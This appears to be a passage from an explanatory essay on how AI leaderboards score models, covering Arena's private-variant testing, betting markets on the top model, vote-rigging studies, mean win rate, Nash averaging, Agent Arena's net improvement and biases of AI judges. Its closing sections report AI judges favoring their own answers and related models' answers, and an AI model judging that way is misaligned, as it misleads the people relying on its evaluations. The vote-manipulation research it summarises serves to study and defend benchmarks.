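Singh and colleagues asked Arena to prohibit developers from withdrawing scores and to limit the number of private variants, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, developers may test several unreleased variants, each under its own anonymous label, as far as Arena's capacity allows. A test runs until the variant has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena privately shares the results and conversations from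 the test with the developer. If a model is already public, Arena completes the test and publishes the score whatever the result.

If a developer releases a variant that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena's 2025 reply planned this only for developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, but it required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current rule gives no number. Arena also doesn't specify whether the votes from private testing still count afterwards. If they do, fresh votes will shrink any boost from a lucky private score but won't remove it entirely.

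Arena has discarded earlier votes at least once. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, though the model had joined those leaderboards in June. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. The same method would remove the effect of luck in a private test from a model's score.

Other rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version is identical to the public one. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena now also keeps a public list of all retired models.

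Developers may soon need fewer human votes to choose a variant. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes a system that learns from past votes to predict new ones and can rank a model in less than an hour. In tests on more than 40 models, it picked the better of two models over 90 percent of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool. Luck in the automatic scores would not carry over to new human votes on the chosen model. However, screening more variants would select more strongly for whatever Arena's voters like.

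### Betting on the leader

People also bet on which model or company will lead Arena. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives monthly trading volumes on the two main exchanges.

| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | $0.29 million |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | $0.47 million |
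| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | $3.23 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.10 million |

Polymarket's monthly contracts are bets on which company has the top model, while Kalshi's are bets on specific models. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the models Kalshi listed won. For December 2026, both exchanges use the text leaderboard without style control and check it on the 31st, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket at noon.

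The rules for ties matter because the top models are often close. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, the winner is the model with the best possible rank in Arena's rank spread. Several models can tie for first by this measure, and Kalshi breaks the tie by higher score, then number of votes, then earlier release date. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, Polymarket's final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI.

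On November 24, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1539 to 1528. The 11-point gap is as large as Arena's estimate of how much testing 50 variants can raise a score by luck, and the leader would be expected to win only 51.6 percent of direct comparisons. If the two models swapped places, the result would change on Kalshi but not on Polymarket, because both belong to Google.

Other contracts are even more sensitive to small differences. Polymarket Explorer's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 15 or later* lists separate bets on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1520, 1530 or 1540 points, with $80,000 to $114,000 traded on each. Ten points, the gap between these bets, is also what luck adds on average when a developer picks the best of ten variants, and new votes have had the least time to correct a model's first score. A Kalshi contract pays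 if a company has the top-ranked model on any day before a set date, so one lucky day is enough even if the company trails for the rest of the period.

Style control can also determine which company wins a Polymarket contract, even when the votes are the same. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August* reproduces Polymarket's rules for August 2025, which used scores without style control. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* shows that by December, Polymarket also had a contract that used the default scores, with style control on.

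*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes a day trader who noticed people misreading a ranking site around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. The trader bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini and made $10,000 within hours. Employees of AI developers could have a more reliable advantage, since Arena shares private results with their companies before the public sees them.

If traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of the digital token UMA can vote to decide it. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that, in about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. Bets on Arena are less open to interpretation than many others because they depend on published scores, but traders could still disagree about a late correction or a renamed model.

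These contracts may have a favorite-longshot bias, as Kalshi's contracts do in general. That would distort the betting prices but not the scores on Arena.

### Vote manipulation

People who bet on which model will lead Arena can also vote on the site and so influence the result. The betting contracts therefore give them a financial motive to vote dishonestly, in addition to any motive developers already have, though a motive alone is not evidence that anyone has done so.

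*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated manipulation using Arena's past votes and found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million can change the top ranks. A few hundred votes can be a large share of one new model's total. The researchers tested several defenses and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found the rankings vulnerable to manipulation. Its researchers, Huang and colleagues, informed Arena in August 2024 and worked with its team on countermeasures. The proposed defenses included user authentication, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious votes. Neither study's experiments affected the live leaderboard.

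More votes remove the effect of luck in private tests, but not necessarily the effect of manipulation. Honest votes will dilute a single burst of false ones, but a continuing campaign can keep the score too high.

### A winner's curse

The selection bias in private tests is an example of the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. On Arena, the variant a developer publishes is likely to be one whose private test score was raised by luck.

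The winner's curse depends on how many results the developer could choose from and how noisy they were, not on a contestant's odds, as the favorite-longshot bias does. It can therefore affect a model at any rank. For example, a model with a true strength of 1500 might score 1514 by luck.

| Opponent's strength | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 37.9% | 36.0% |
| 1400 | 65.8% | 64.0% |

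The model does about two percentage points worse than predicted both as the underdog and as the favorite. With a favorite-longshot bias, it would do worse than predicted as the underdog and better as the favorite.

Since predictions depend only on differences between scores, the winner's curse also cancels out on average if every model benefits equally. If every developer published the best of 50 equal variants, with 3,000 votes for each, all scores would be about 14 points too high, but the gaps between them would be correct on average. The predictions go wrong when some developers test more variants than others. By the same arithmetic, testing 27 equal variants would have given Meta an average advantage from luck of about 13 points over Reka, which tested only one.

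## Scores measured against the average model: HELM and Agent Arena

Some leaderboards skip the Bradley–Terry fit and compare each model with the average of all the models on the leaderboard. Stanford University's HELM did this with test results, and Arena has done it since June 2026 with records of AI agents at work. This is simpler than fitting ratings, but the average changes whenever a model joins or leaves.

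### Mean win rate

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios, or kinds of task. Until then, a typical model had published results on 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. The team raised this to 96 percent, so it could compare nearly all the models on the same tasks.

The scenarios measure accuracy in different ways, so adding up the raw scores would make little sense. HELM counted wins instead. On each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average over scenarios. If there are n models and no ties, a model in place r outscores n − r of the n − 1 others, so

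win rate = (n − r) / (n − 1).

A model that ranks third among 30 beats 27 of the other 29, a win rate of 93 percent. The mean win rate therefore contains the same information as a model's average rank. Voting theorists call this method a Borda count, in which a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

Counting wins ignores margins, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points has the same effect as a lead of 30. It also ignores how well the models perform overall, since the win rates on a scenario always average 50 percent, whether the models solve nearly all of its problems or hardly any.

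Adding weaker models can even reverse the order of two stronger ones. In this example, A and B are on the leaderboard first, and D and E join later.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 66.7 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 72 | 64 | 60 | 65.3 | 33% | 78% |
| D | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55.0 | – | 44% |
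| E | 55 | 45 | 52 | 50.7 | – | 11% |

D and E have lower mean scores than both A and B, but on task 3 they score between A and B. B now ranks three places above A on that task, while A still ranks one place above B on each of the two tasks it wins, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

HELM Capabilities, which the Stanford team released in March 2025, ranks models by mean score instead. It converts results to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them across five tests, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, conversation and mathematics. A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison, and large leads count for more than small ones.

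The drawback is that the result now depends on each task's scale. Suppose task 3 used a different scale, on which the same answers from A and B earned 40 and 70 instead of 50 and 60. B's mean would then be 68.7 and A's 63.3. A test on which models' scores differ widely also has more influence than one on which they are close, even if nobody intended this. Mean win rate avoids both problems, which was a good reason to use it on scenarios as varied as HELM's.

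### Irrelevant models

The reversal in the table isn't a quirk of mean win rate. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

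- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter determines the whole result.

A benchmark that combines rankings from several tasks and keeps any order that all the tasks share must therefore either follow one task alone or sometimes let other models affect the order of A and B.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the ranking, which they call diversity, and how sensitive the overall ranking is to irrelevant changes. Across eleven benchmarks that combine rankings and seven that average scores, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The example above shows why this happens with rankings. If all three tasks had put the models in the same order, D and E couldn't have landed between B and A on only one of them, but a single task would then have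 been enough to rank the models.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order. The trade-off still appeared in benchmarks that average scores, where the irrelevant changes were to the tasks. HELM's switch to mean scores therefore removes the effect of other models, but irrelevant changes to the tasks may still affect the ranking.

### Copies

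Copying a model adds no information, but it can still change a ranking based on average win rates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. All three average 50 percent. If C then enters three times, and copies of C split their games evenly, the averages become:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against each C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30%, three times | 40% |
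| B | 30% | – | 70%, three times | 60% |
| C (each copy) | 70% | 30% | 50%, twice | 50% |

With still more copies, B's average approaches 70 percent and A's approaches 30. Unlike the favorite-longshot bias, this error doesn't consistently favor strong or weak models. A and B started level, and B gained only because it does well against the copied model. A Bradley–Terry fit wouldn't help, because when every pair meets equally often, it ranks the models in the order of their average win rates.

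Cycles this strong can arise in head-to-head contests but not on a benchmark like HELM, which ranks all the models in a single order on each task. That order can satisfy at most two of the three relations "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so in a balanced cycle each model can beat the next on at most two-thirds of the tasks. At that limit, three copies of C would raise B to 58 percent instead of 60.

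Public leaderboards rarely include exact copies of a model, but they often include closely related entries. In August 2026, for example, Agent Arena listed GPT-5.5 at three settings for how long the model reasons before it acts.

### Nash averaging and its successors

David Balduzzi, Karl Tuyls and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), which weights opponents so that copies have no effect. The weights come from an imagined game in which two players each secretly choose a model, and the models then compete. A player who always chose A would lose to one who chose C, so each player has to mix choices unpredictably. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mix. In the 70 percent cycle, each player chooses A, B and C one-third of the time.

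A model's score is its average result against opponents in these proportions. A therefore scores one-third of 50 percent (against itself), plus one-third of 70, plus one-third of 30, or 50 percent. B and C score the same. If C enters three times, the extra copies give the players no new way to win, so C's total weight stays at one-third. The method divides that weight equally among the copies, and all scores remain at 50 percent. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate, but the weights are the same in this example.

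This solves the problem of copies but creates two others. Every model that the players use at equilibrium gets the same score, which accurately describes a cycle but doesn't help someone choose one model. And if one model beats every rival more than half the time, the players always choose it, so every other model's score depends only on its results against that champion. Suppose X wins 30 percent of its games against the champion and Y wins 35 percent. Y will rank above X even if X beats Y 80 percent of the time and does better than Y against every remaining model.

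Small errors in the data can also change scores substantially. Suppose C beats A only 50.5 percent of the time, while A still beats B and B beats C 70 percent of the time. Using win rates, the players choose A and C about 49 percent of the time each and B about 1 percent, and all three models score 50 percent. If C's win rate against A falls to 49.5 percent, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight. C's score falls only to 49.5 percent, but B's falls to 30. Even with 1,000 comparisons between A and C, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily decide whether B ties for first or finishes far behind.

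Nash averaging removes the effect of copies, but its weights still depend on which models are present. If a new model beat all the others, it would receive all the weight, and every other model's score would then be its result against the new model.

Later methods extend the idea to more complicated comparisons. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out that copied prompts can distort Elo-style ratings just as copied models can. If many users send nearly the same request, models that handle it well gain points each time. Their method is a game in which one player chooses prompts and two choose models, which makes the ratings robust to both kinds of copying.

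*Deviation Ratings* (Luke Marris, Siqi Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general version. Earlier methods unaffected by copies worked only for two players with directly opposed interests. Deviation ratings work for any number of players, even if their interests partly coincide. They rate a model by what a player would gain or lose by always switching to it.

The weights in these methods come from a game, so they don't reflect what people need. A million similar prompts may be redundant for telling models apart, but they come from a million people who want a good answer. If the method gives those prompts little weight, its ratings are a worse guide to how satisfied a typical user will be. The ratings are also harder to explain than an average win rate, which anyone can check by counting.

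### Agent Arena's net improvement

Arena launched Agent Arena on June 4, 2026. In Agent Mode, a user gives a whole job to an AI agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands. The leaderboard ranks orchestrators, the main models that decide which tools to use. According to Arena, users set 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5 percent were writing code, 10.8 percent research, and 10.6 percent planning and brainstorming.

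In Agent Arena, the user sees only one agent, so there is no pair of answers to vote on as in Chatbot Arena. Arena assigns each new session to a randomly chosen model and doesn't reveal which one, even afterwards. If users could choose, they might save their hardest jobs for the model they thought best, and its failures would then partly reflect the difficulty of those jobs. Random assignment gives every model roughly the same mix of jobs and users, so any difference in results beyond noise comes from the model.

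Arena calls its score "net improvement". For n models with average outcomes p₁ to pₙ, the score of model i is

net improvement = pᵢ − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The second term is the baseline, which Arena normally makes uniform, meaning that every model counts equally however many sessions it has had. This is sensible because a baseline weighted by sessions would rise whenever Arena sent more users to its strongest models.

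Suppose models A, B and C succeed in 60, 50 and 40 percent of tasks.

| Situation | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three models | 50% | +10 | 0 | −10 | – |
| D joins, succeeding 70% of the time | 55% | +5 | −5 | −15 | +15 |
| Original three each lose 10 points | 40% | +10 | 0 | −10 | – |

A's score halves when D is added, although A works as well as before. But adding a model shifts all existing scores by the same amount, so it can't reverse the order of two existing models or change the gap between them. In this respect, net improvement is much safer than mean win rate.

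The table's last row is a more serious problem, because it means the leaderboard can't show whether agents in general are becoming more reliable or less reliable.

In Agent Arena, a stronger newcomer's results alone are enough to lower every other model's score. On its help page, Arena (2026) compares this to a smarter competitor making a game of chess harder. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a chess player's rating changes only when they play, not when a grandmaster joins the list.

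One outlier can noticeably shift the scores on a short list. Arena launched the leaderboard with scores for 18 models, from GPT-5.5 (High) at +10.7 percent to Grok 4.3 at −25.1 percent. Without Grok 4.3 in the baseline, the other scores would have been about 1.5 points lower. Multiple entries for the same model have less effect on a longer list. In August, when the leaderboard had 49 entries, listing GPT-5.5 once instead of three times would have raised the other scores by only about 0.3 points.

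### What the scores average

Arena calculates net improvement separately for several signals and then averages them with equal weights. The five original signals were:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints.
- Steerability: whether the agent's attempt to fix something satisfied a user who had corrected it.
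- Bash recovery: how many commands the agent needed to get back on track after a mistake on the command line.
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Random assignment makes the sessions comparable, but steerability and bash recovery originally used only sessions in which something had gone wrong. Those sessions weren't comparable, because a better model makes fewer and different mistakes. Suppose model X makes command-line errors in 10 tasks, all hard, and recovers quickly in 5. Model Y makes errors in the same 10 tasks, again recovering quickly in 5, and in 30 easy tasks, where it recovers quickly in 27. Y looks better because it recovers quickly 80 percent of the time and X only 50 percent, even though Y makes four times as many errors and is slow to recover from 8 of them, compared with 5 for X.

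Arena recognized this problem and changed both signals. Since September 30, steerability has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for needing no correction. Since October 12, the command-line signal, now called Bash Reliability, has counted failures per command. An AI judge decides which failures were the agent's fault, because the old rules had counted some empty searches and correct tests as errors.

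Feedback causes a similar problem. Agent Arena can randomize which model each user gets, but not which users click a button or write "looks great". If satisfied users of one model leave without comment while satisfied users of another say thanks, the models' scores will differ even if they work equally well.

As an exception to random assignment, Arena may also switch to another model partway through if a response seems likely to fail and break the session. The effect on scores depends on how Arena counts those sessions. Leaving them out would inflate the scores of the models that fail most often, while counting them fully for the original model could give it credit for its replacement's work.

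### GPT-5.5 from June to August

On the Arena (2026) leaderboard, GPT-5.5 (High) had fallen from first place at +10.7 percent to ninth at +7.73 percent by August 13. The list had grown from 18 to 49 models and covered almost 1.8 million sessions. Many of the new models were strong, including Claude Opus 5 (High), which led with +12.19 percent.

A rising baseline could explain part of the drop, but it may not explain all of it, because it should lower every score equally and two other models from the June list fell by less. If the 18 original models all stayed on the list, 31 joined. To lower the other scores by 3 points, the newcomers' average would have to be 4.7 points above the June average, which is plausible.

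| Model | June | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (High) | +10.7% | +7.73% | −3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1% | +6.89% | −1.2 points |
| GPT-5.5, standard setting | +7.5% | +6.35% | −1.2 points |

A higher baseline may therefore explain a fall of about 1.2 points, since newcomers would only need to be 1.9 points above the June average to cause it. It can't explain why GPT-5.5 (High) fell 1.8 points further than the other two. The gap between the two settings of GPT-5.5 also shrank, from 3.2 points to 1.4, and a change in the baseline can't affect that gap because it shifts both scores equally.

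The winner's curse probably explains some of the rest. GPT-5.5 (High) led the June list, so its early score may have been partly luck, which more sessions would have corrected.

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that scores reflect agents' current strengths and weaknesses. The August score therefore depended more on summer users and their tasks. Suppose one model succeeds in 80 percent of coding tasks and 40 percent of research tasks, while another succeeds in 60 percent of both. If tasks are split evenly between coding and research, both models score 60 percent. If coding falls to 40 percent of tasks, the first model drops to 56 percent and the second stays at 60, though neither has become better or worse at coding or research.

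Users' standards may also have changed. Someone who has worked with Claude Opus 5 might complain about an answer that would have impressed them in June. If this lowered every model's results equally, no score would move, but users may have become stricter about some weaknesses than others. Changes to Agent Mode's tools could also suit some models better than others. The new definitions of steerability and bash errors can't be the cause, because they came after August.

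Those definitions complicate later comparisons. In October, Arena showed Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35 percent, far above the best score in August. Some of this increase may come from a better model. But Arena had found that the newest models needed fewer corrections, which the old steerability signal did not capture. The new definition therefore probably widened their lead.

### The November index

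On November 18, 2026, Arena replaced these percentages with an index. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's changelog, the new scores are anchored to a set of established models from one release to the next, so that a model's score doesn't fall just because the field's average changes. Arena's help page, updated the same day, still describes a comparison with the average model.

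Anchoring can keep new models from changing the baseline. Suppose the original A, B and C become the anchors, and scores are still differences from their average of 50 percent. When D joins with 70 percent, it gets +20, and A stays at +10 instead of dropping to +5. Extra settings of one model don't change the baseline either, provided that Arena doesn't add them to the anchors.

However, anchoring doesn't supply an absolute level. If all four models lose 10 points, the anchors' average falls to 40 percent and every score stays the same. A change in one anchor can also shift the other models' scores. If A alone falls from 60 to 51 percent because its developer alters it, the baseline drops by 3 points and D rises from +20 to +23 without improving. With ten anchors instead of three, the same change would add only 0.9 points, so a larger set is safer. For the same reason, using several anchors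 has an advantage over fixing the scale with a single model, as Chatbot Arena does.

Arena may have to replace its anchors as developers withdraw old models. It could link the old and new sets by measuring both in the same period, but each link would add error. If the links had independent standard errors of 1 point, nine replacements would add a standard error of 3 points to comparisons between the oldest and newest scores. Small improvements over several years would then be hard to distinguish from this error.

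Arena retired the tool hallucination signal on the same day because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. Removing a signal on which models hardly differ widens the gaps between their average scores. If one model leads another by 10 points on each of four signals and ties on the fifth, its average lead is 8 points. Removing the fifth signal raises that lead to 10, so anyone comparing raw scores from before and after the change might think the leader had pulled further ahead.

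The new index also looks much more like a chess rating. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22 covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) leads with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5 (Max). Agent Arena doesn't fit its scores to head-to-head results, so a 107-point lead doesn't imply an expected score of 65 percent, as it would on the Elo scale.

Readers can still switch to the raw signal scores. If these are plain success rates, they could reveal a decline across all models that the index would hide. But they couldn't show whether the agents had become worse or users had started asking for harder things. To tell which, Arena would need to give agents some of the same tasks every month and grade the results by the same standard.

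## AI judges that compare answers in pairs

Agent Arena depends on users' reactions, which take time to collect. AI judges are faster and cheaper. A benchmark turns the judges' verdicts into a win rate or an Elo-style rating, and either score depends on both the judge and the opponents.

### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GDPval-AA

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with a fixed opponent, called the baseline. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the original settings.

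| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

In AlpacaEval, the judge names the better answer with a single letter, and the benchmark records how probable each letter was. If the letter for a model's answer has a probability of 90 percent on one prompt and 40 percent on another, the model's win rate over the two is 65 percent. AlpacaEval then adjusts the win rate for the length of the answers. In Arena-Hard, the judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers twice, once in each order, and gives one of five verdicts each time. Arena-Hard 2.0 also adjusts for length and formatting, much as Chatbot Arena's style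 control does.

GDPval-AA, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares models with a pool of other models instead of a fixed baseline. Its tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations like those professionals make. According to Epoch AI, the original GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and human experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes a version in which models can use a command line and a web browser, and their Elo ratings come from blind comparisons with one another.

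In the current version, 2.1, a panel of AI judges compares the work, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting has a fixed rating of 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model rated 1700 should therefore win 64 percent of its comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Earlier versions used other scales. In the first, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Version 2, from June 2026, set the work of human experts at about 1000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, so a rating above 1000 meant the judges preferred the model's work to the experts' more often than not. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale again in September. Ratings from different versions therefore aren't comparable. Fixing a language model at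 1600 also doesn't by itself show how models compare with people.

GDPval-AA no longer counts toward the company's Intelligence Index, which consists mostly of absolute test scores. But 15 percent of version 5.0 comes from AA-Briefcase, which also uses Elo ratings, so part of the index is still pool-relative.

### How the baseline affects the ranking

A baseline much weaker or stronger than the candidate can more than double the uncertainty in the candidate's score. With 500 prompts and no ties, the estimated rating gap between the two has a standard error of about 16 points if they are equally strong, and about 36 points if the candidate wins 95 percent of the time.

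Lushtaku and colleagues found that Arena-Hard v2.0 hardly separated three small open models. Tiny Aya Global and Apertus 8B each won 2 percent of their comparisons, and EuroLLM 9B won 1 percent. Comparisons with many different Arena models gave Tiny Aya Global an Elo rating of 600, Apertus 8B 586 and EuroLLM 9B 499. The first two were still too close to rank, but EuroLLM 9B was clearly weaker than Tiny Aya Global.

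According to Kargi and Salinas, a ranking can also change with the baseline because judges are intransitive. They cite *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 study by Yi Xu and colleagues. For example, model X might rank above model Y when a judge compares both with baseline P, but below Y when it compares both with baseline Q.

| Model | Win rate against P | Win rate against Q | Win rate against the other model |
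|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Y | 50% | 55% | 45% |

System X ranks first if system P is the baseline, and system Y ranks first if system Q is. X beats Y, Y beats Q, and Q beats X, but a benchmark with one baseline can't detect this cycle because it never compares X with Y.

A judge can produce cycles without making any careless mistakes. Suppose three answers to one prompt have these merits, with 3 the best:

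| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge that picks the answer that is better on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the judge graded each answer alone by adding up its points, all three would get 6. Separate grades can't form a cycle on a single prompt, because numbers are ordered. Over many prompts, the models can still form a cycle, since each may win on a different set of prompts.

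Kargi and Salinas recommend comparing a new model with many opponents and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as do Lushtaku and colleagues. In the example with baselines P and Q, X and Y would each average 52.5 percent against the two, so neither would benefit from a favorable choice of baseline. The result still depends on which opponents are in the pool and, as in the example of copied models, on how many of them are alike.

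### Comparing answers or grading them one at a time

A judge can also grade each answer alone, which gives an absolute score. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested both methods on 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and separately chose the better paper in each of 1,160 pairs. Huang and Zhou converted these choices to Elo ratings and then to the same 1-to-10 scale.

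| Result | Single ratings | Pairwise Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human reviewers' scores | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Average excess over reviewers' scores | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Share of papers below 6 that the judge also put below 6 | 4.3% | 66.4% |

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, but the single ratings were so high that nearly every paper passed, and 87 papers shared the highest score. Elo caught far more of the weak papers, partly because Huang and Zhou stretched the ratings so that the lowest-rated paper always got a 1 and the highest a 10. A pool of excellent papers would have received the same range of scores, so this part of the advantage would disappear if the pool had no weak papers.

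Huang and Zhou then tested all 11,513 scored submissions and had each method reject 59.5 percent of them, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Single ratings reached 0.11 with about a quarter as many calls to the AI model as Elo, which reached 0.08. Both methods did poorly, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method was, and one human reviewer compared with the others reached 0.34.

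In a 2025 study that Huang and Zhou cite, pairwise comparison selected more highly cited papers than single ratings did, because most of the single ratings were 6 or 7. Single ratings can also be unstable. When GPT-4o-mini rated all the submissions three times, its ratings agreed poorly between runs. Comparison is therefore useful when many answers would otherwise get the same grade, but the ICLR results suggest much of its apparent advantage comes from spreading out the scores rather than ranking the answers better.

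A judge can also combine the two methods. Arena's AutoEval learned from votes between pairs of answers but scores each answer separately. Arena reports that AutoEval predicts people's votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

### Presentation that changes the verdict

AI judges often respond to how an answer looks. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University that tested five features of presentation. On average, changing one feature reversed 28.6 percent of verdicts. GPT-4o reversed 39.4 percent of its verdicts after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists and, in a separate test, 36.6 percent after changes in length.

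In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that style affected five AI judges far more than position did. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Replacing a Gemini judge with Claude could therefore lower the scores of models that write long answers, even if every answer stayed the same.

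Small biases can easily reverse a verdict when two answers are close. Suppose a judge would grade one answer 8.1 out of 10 and another 8.2, but formatting the first as a list raises its grade to 8.4. The first answer now wins the comparison. A benchmark that averages grades would record a change of 0.3 points, while one that counts wins would record a win instead of a loss. Huang and Zhou also cite a 2025 study by Tripathi and colleagues to support the point that comparative methods have biases of their own. But grading the answers separately wouldn't prevent the reversal in this example if someone then ranked them by grade.

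### Self-preference and related models

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favor its own answers. In a pool, it also lowers other models' scores, because every extra win for one model is a loss for another. If ten models are equally good but a judge picks its relatives in 60 percent of their comparisons with unrelated models, the unrelated models win only 40 percent of those comparisons instead of the expected 50.

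| Relatives in the pool | Relatives' average win rate | Other models' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The win rate of a model unrelated to the judge drops as the judge's developer enters more models, even if the judge's bias and the quality of the answers stay the same. In an Elo-style rating, models related to the judge lead the others by 70 points in all three cases. This consistency is one advantage of a Bradley–Terry fit over an average win rate, but the 70-point lead is still an error.

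A fixed baseline doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline in AlpacaEval. If it chose its own answers over equally good ones 60 percent of the time, an unrelated model of equal quality would score 40 percent. A closely related model whose answers the judge favored as much as its own would score 50 percent and rank higher without being better. The order of the unrelated models would hardly change, since the bias would affect them all about equally.

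Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favor models from their own family and models trained on their outputs, which can come from other developers. This bias is harder to detect because developers don't always say where their training data came from. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine AI judges with human experts and found that some favored both their own answers and those of related models.

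Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 30, 2026) that AI judges choose their own responses 70 percent more often than people choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40 percent of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68 percent. That would raise its rating relative to its opponents by about 200 points.

Comparing a judge's choices with human votes is a better way to measure self-preference than counting how often the judge picks its own answers, because a strong model's answers should win often. But human voters can be wrong. If a model answers more accurately than its rivals and also notices errors that voters miss when it judges, some of its disagreement with voters will look like self-preference.

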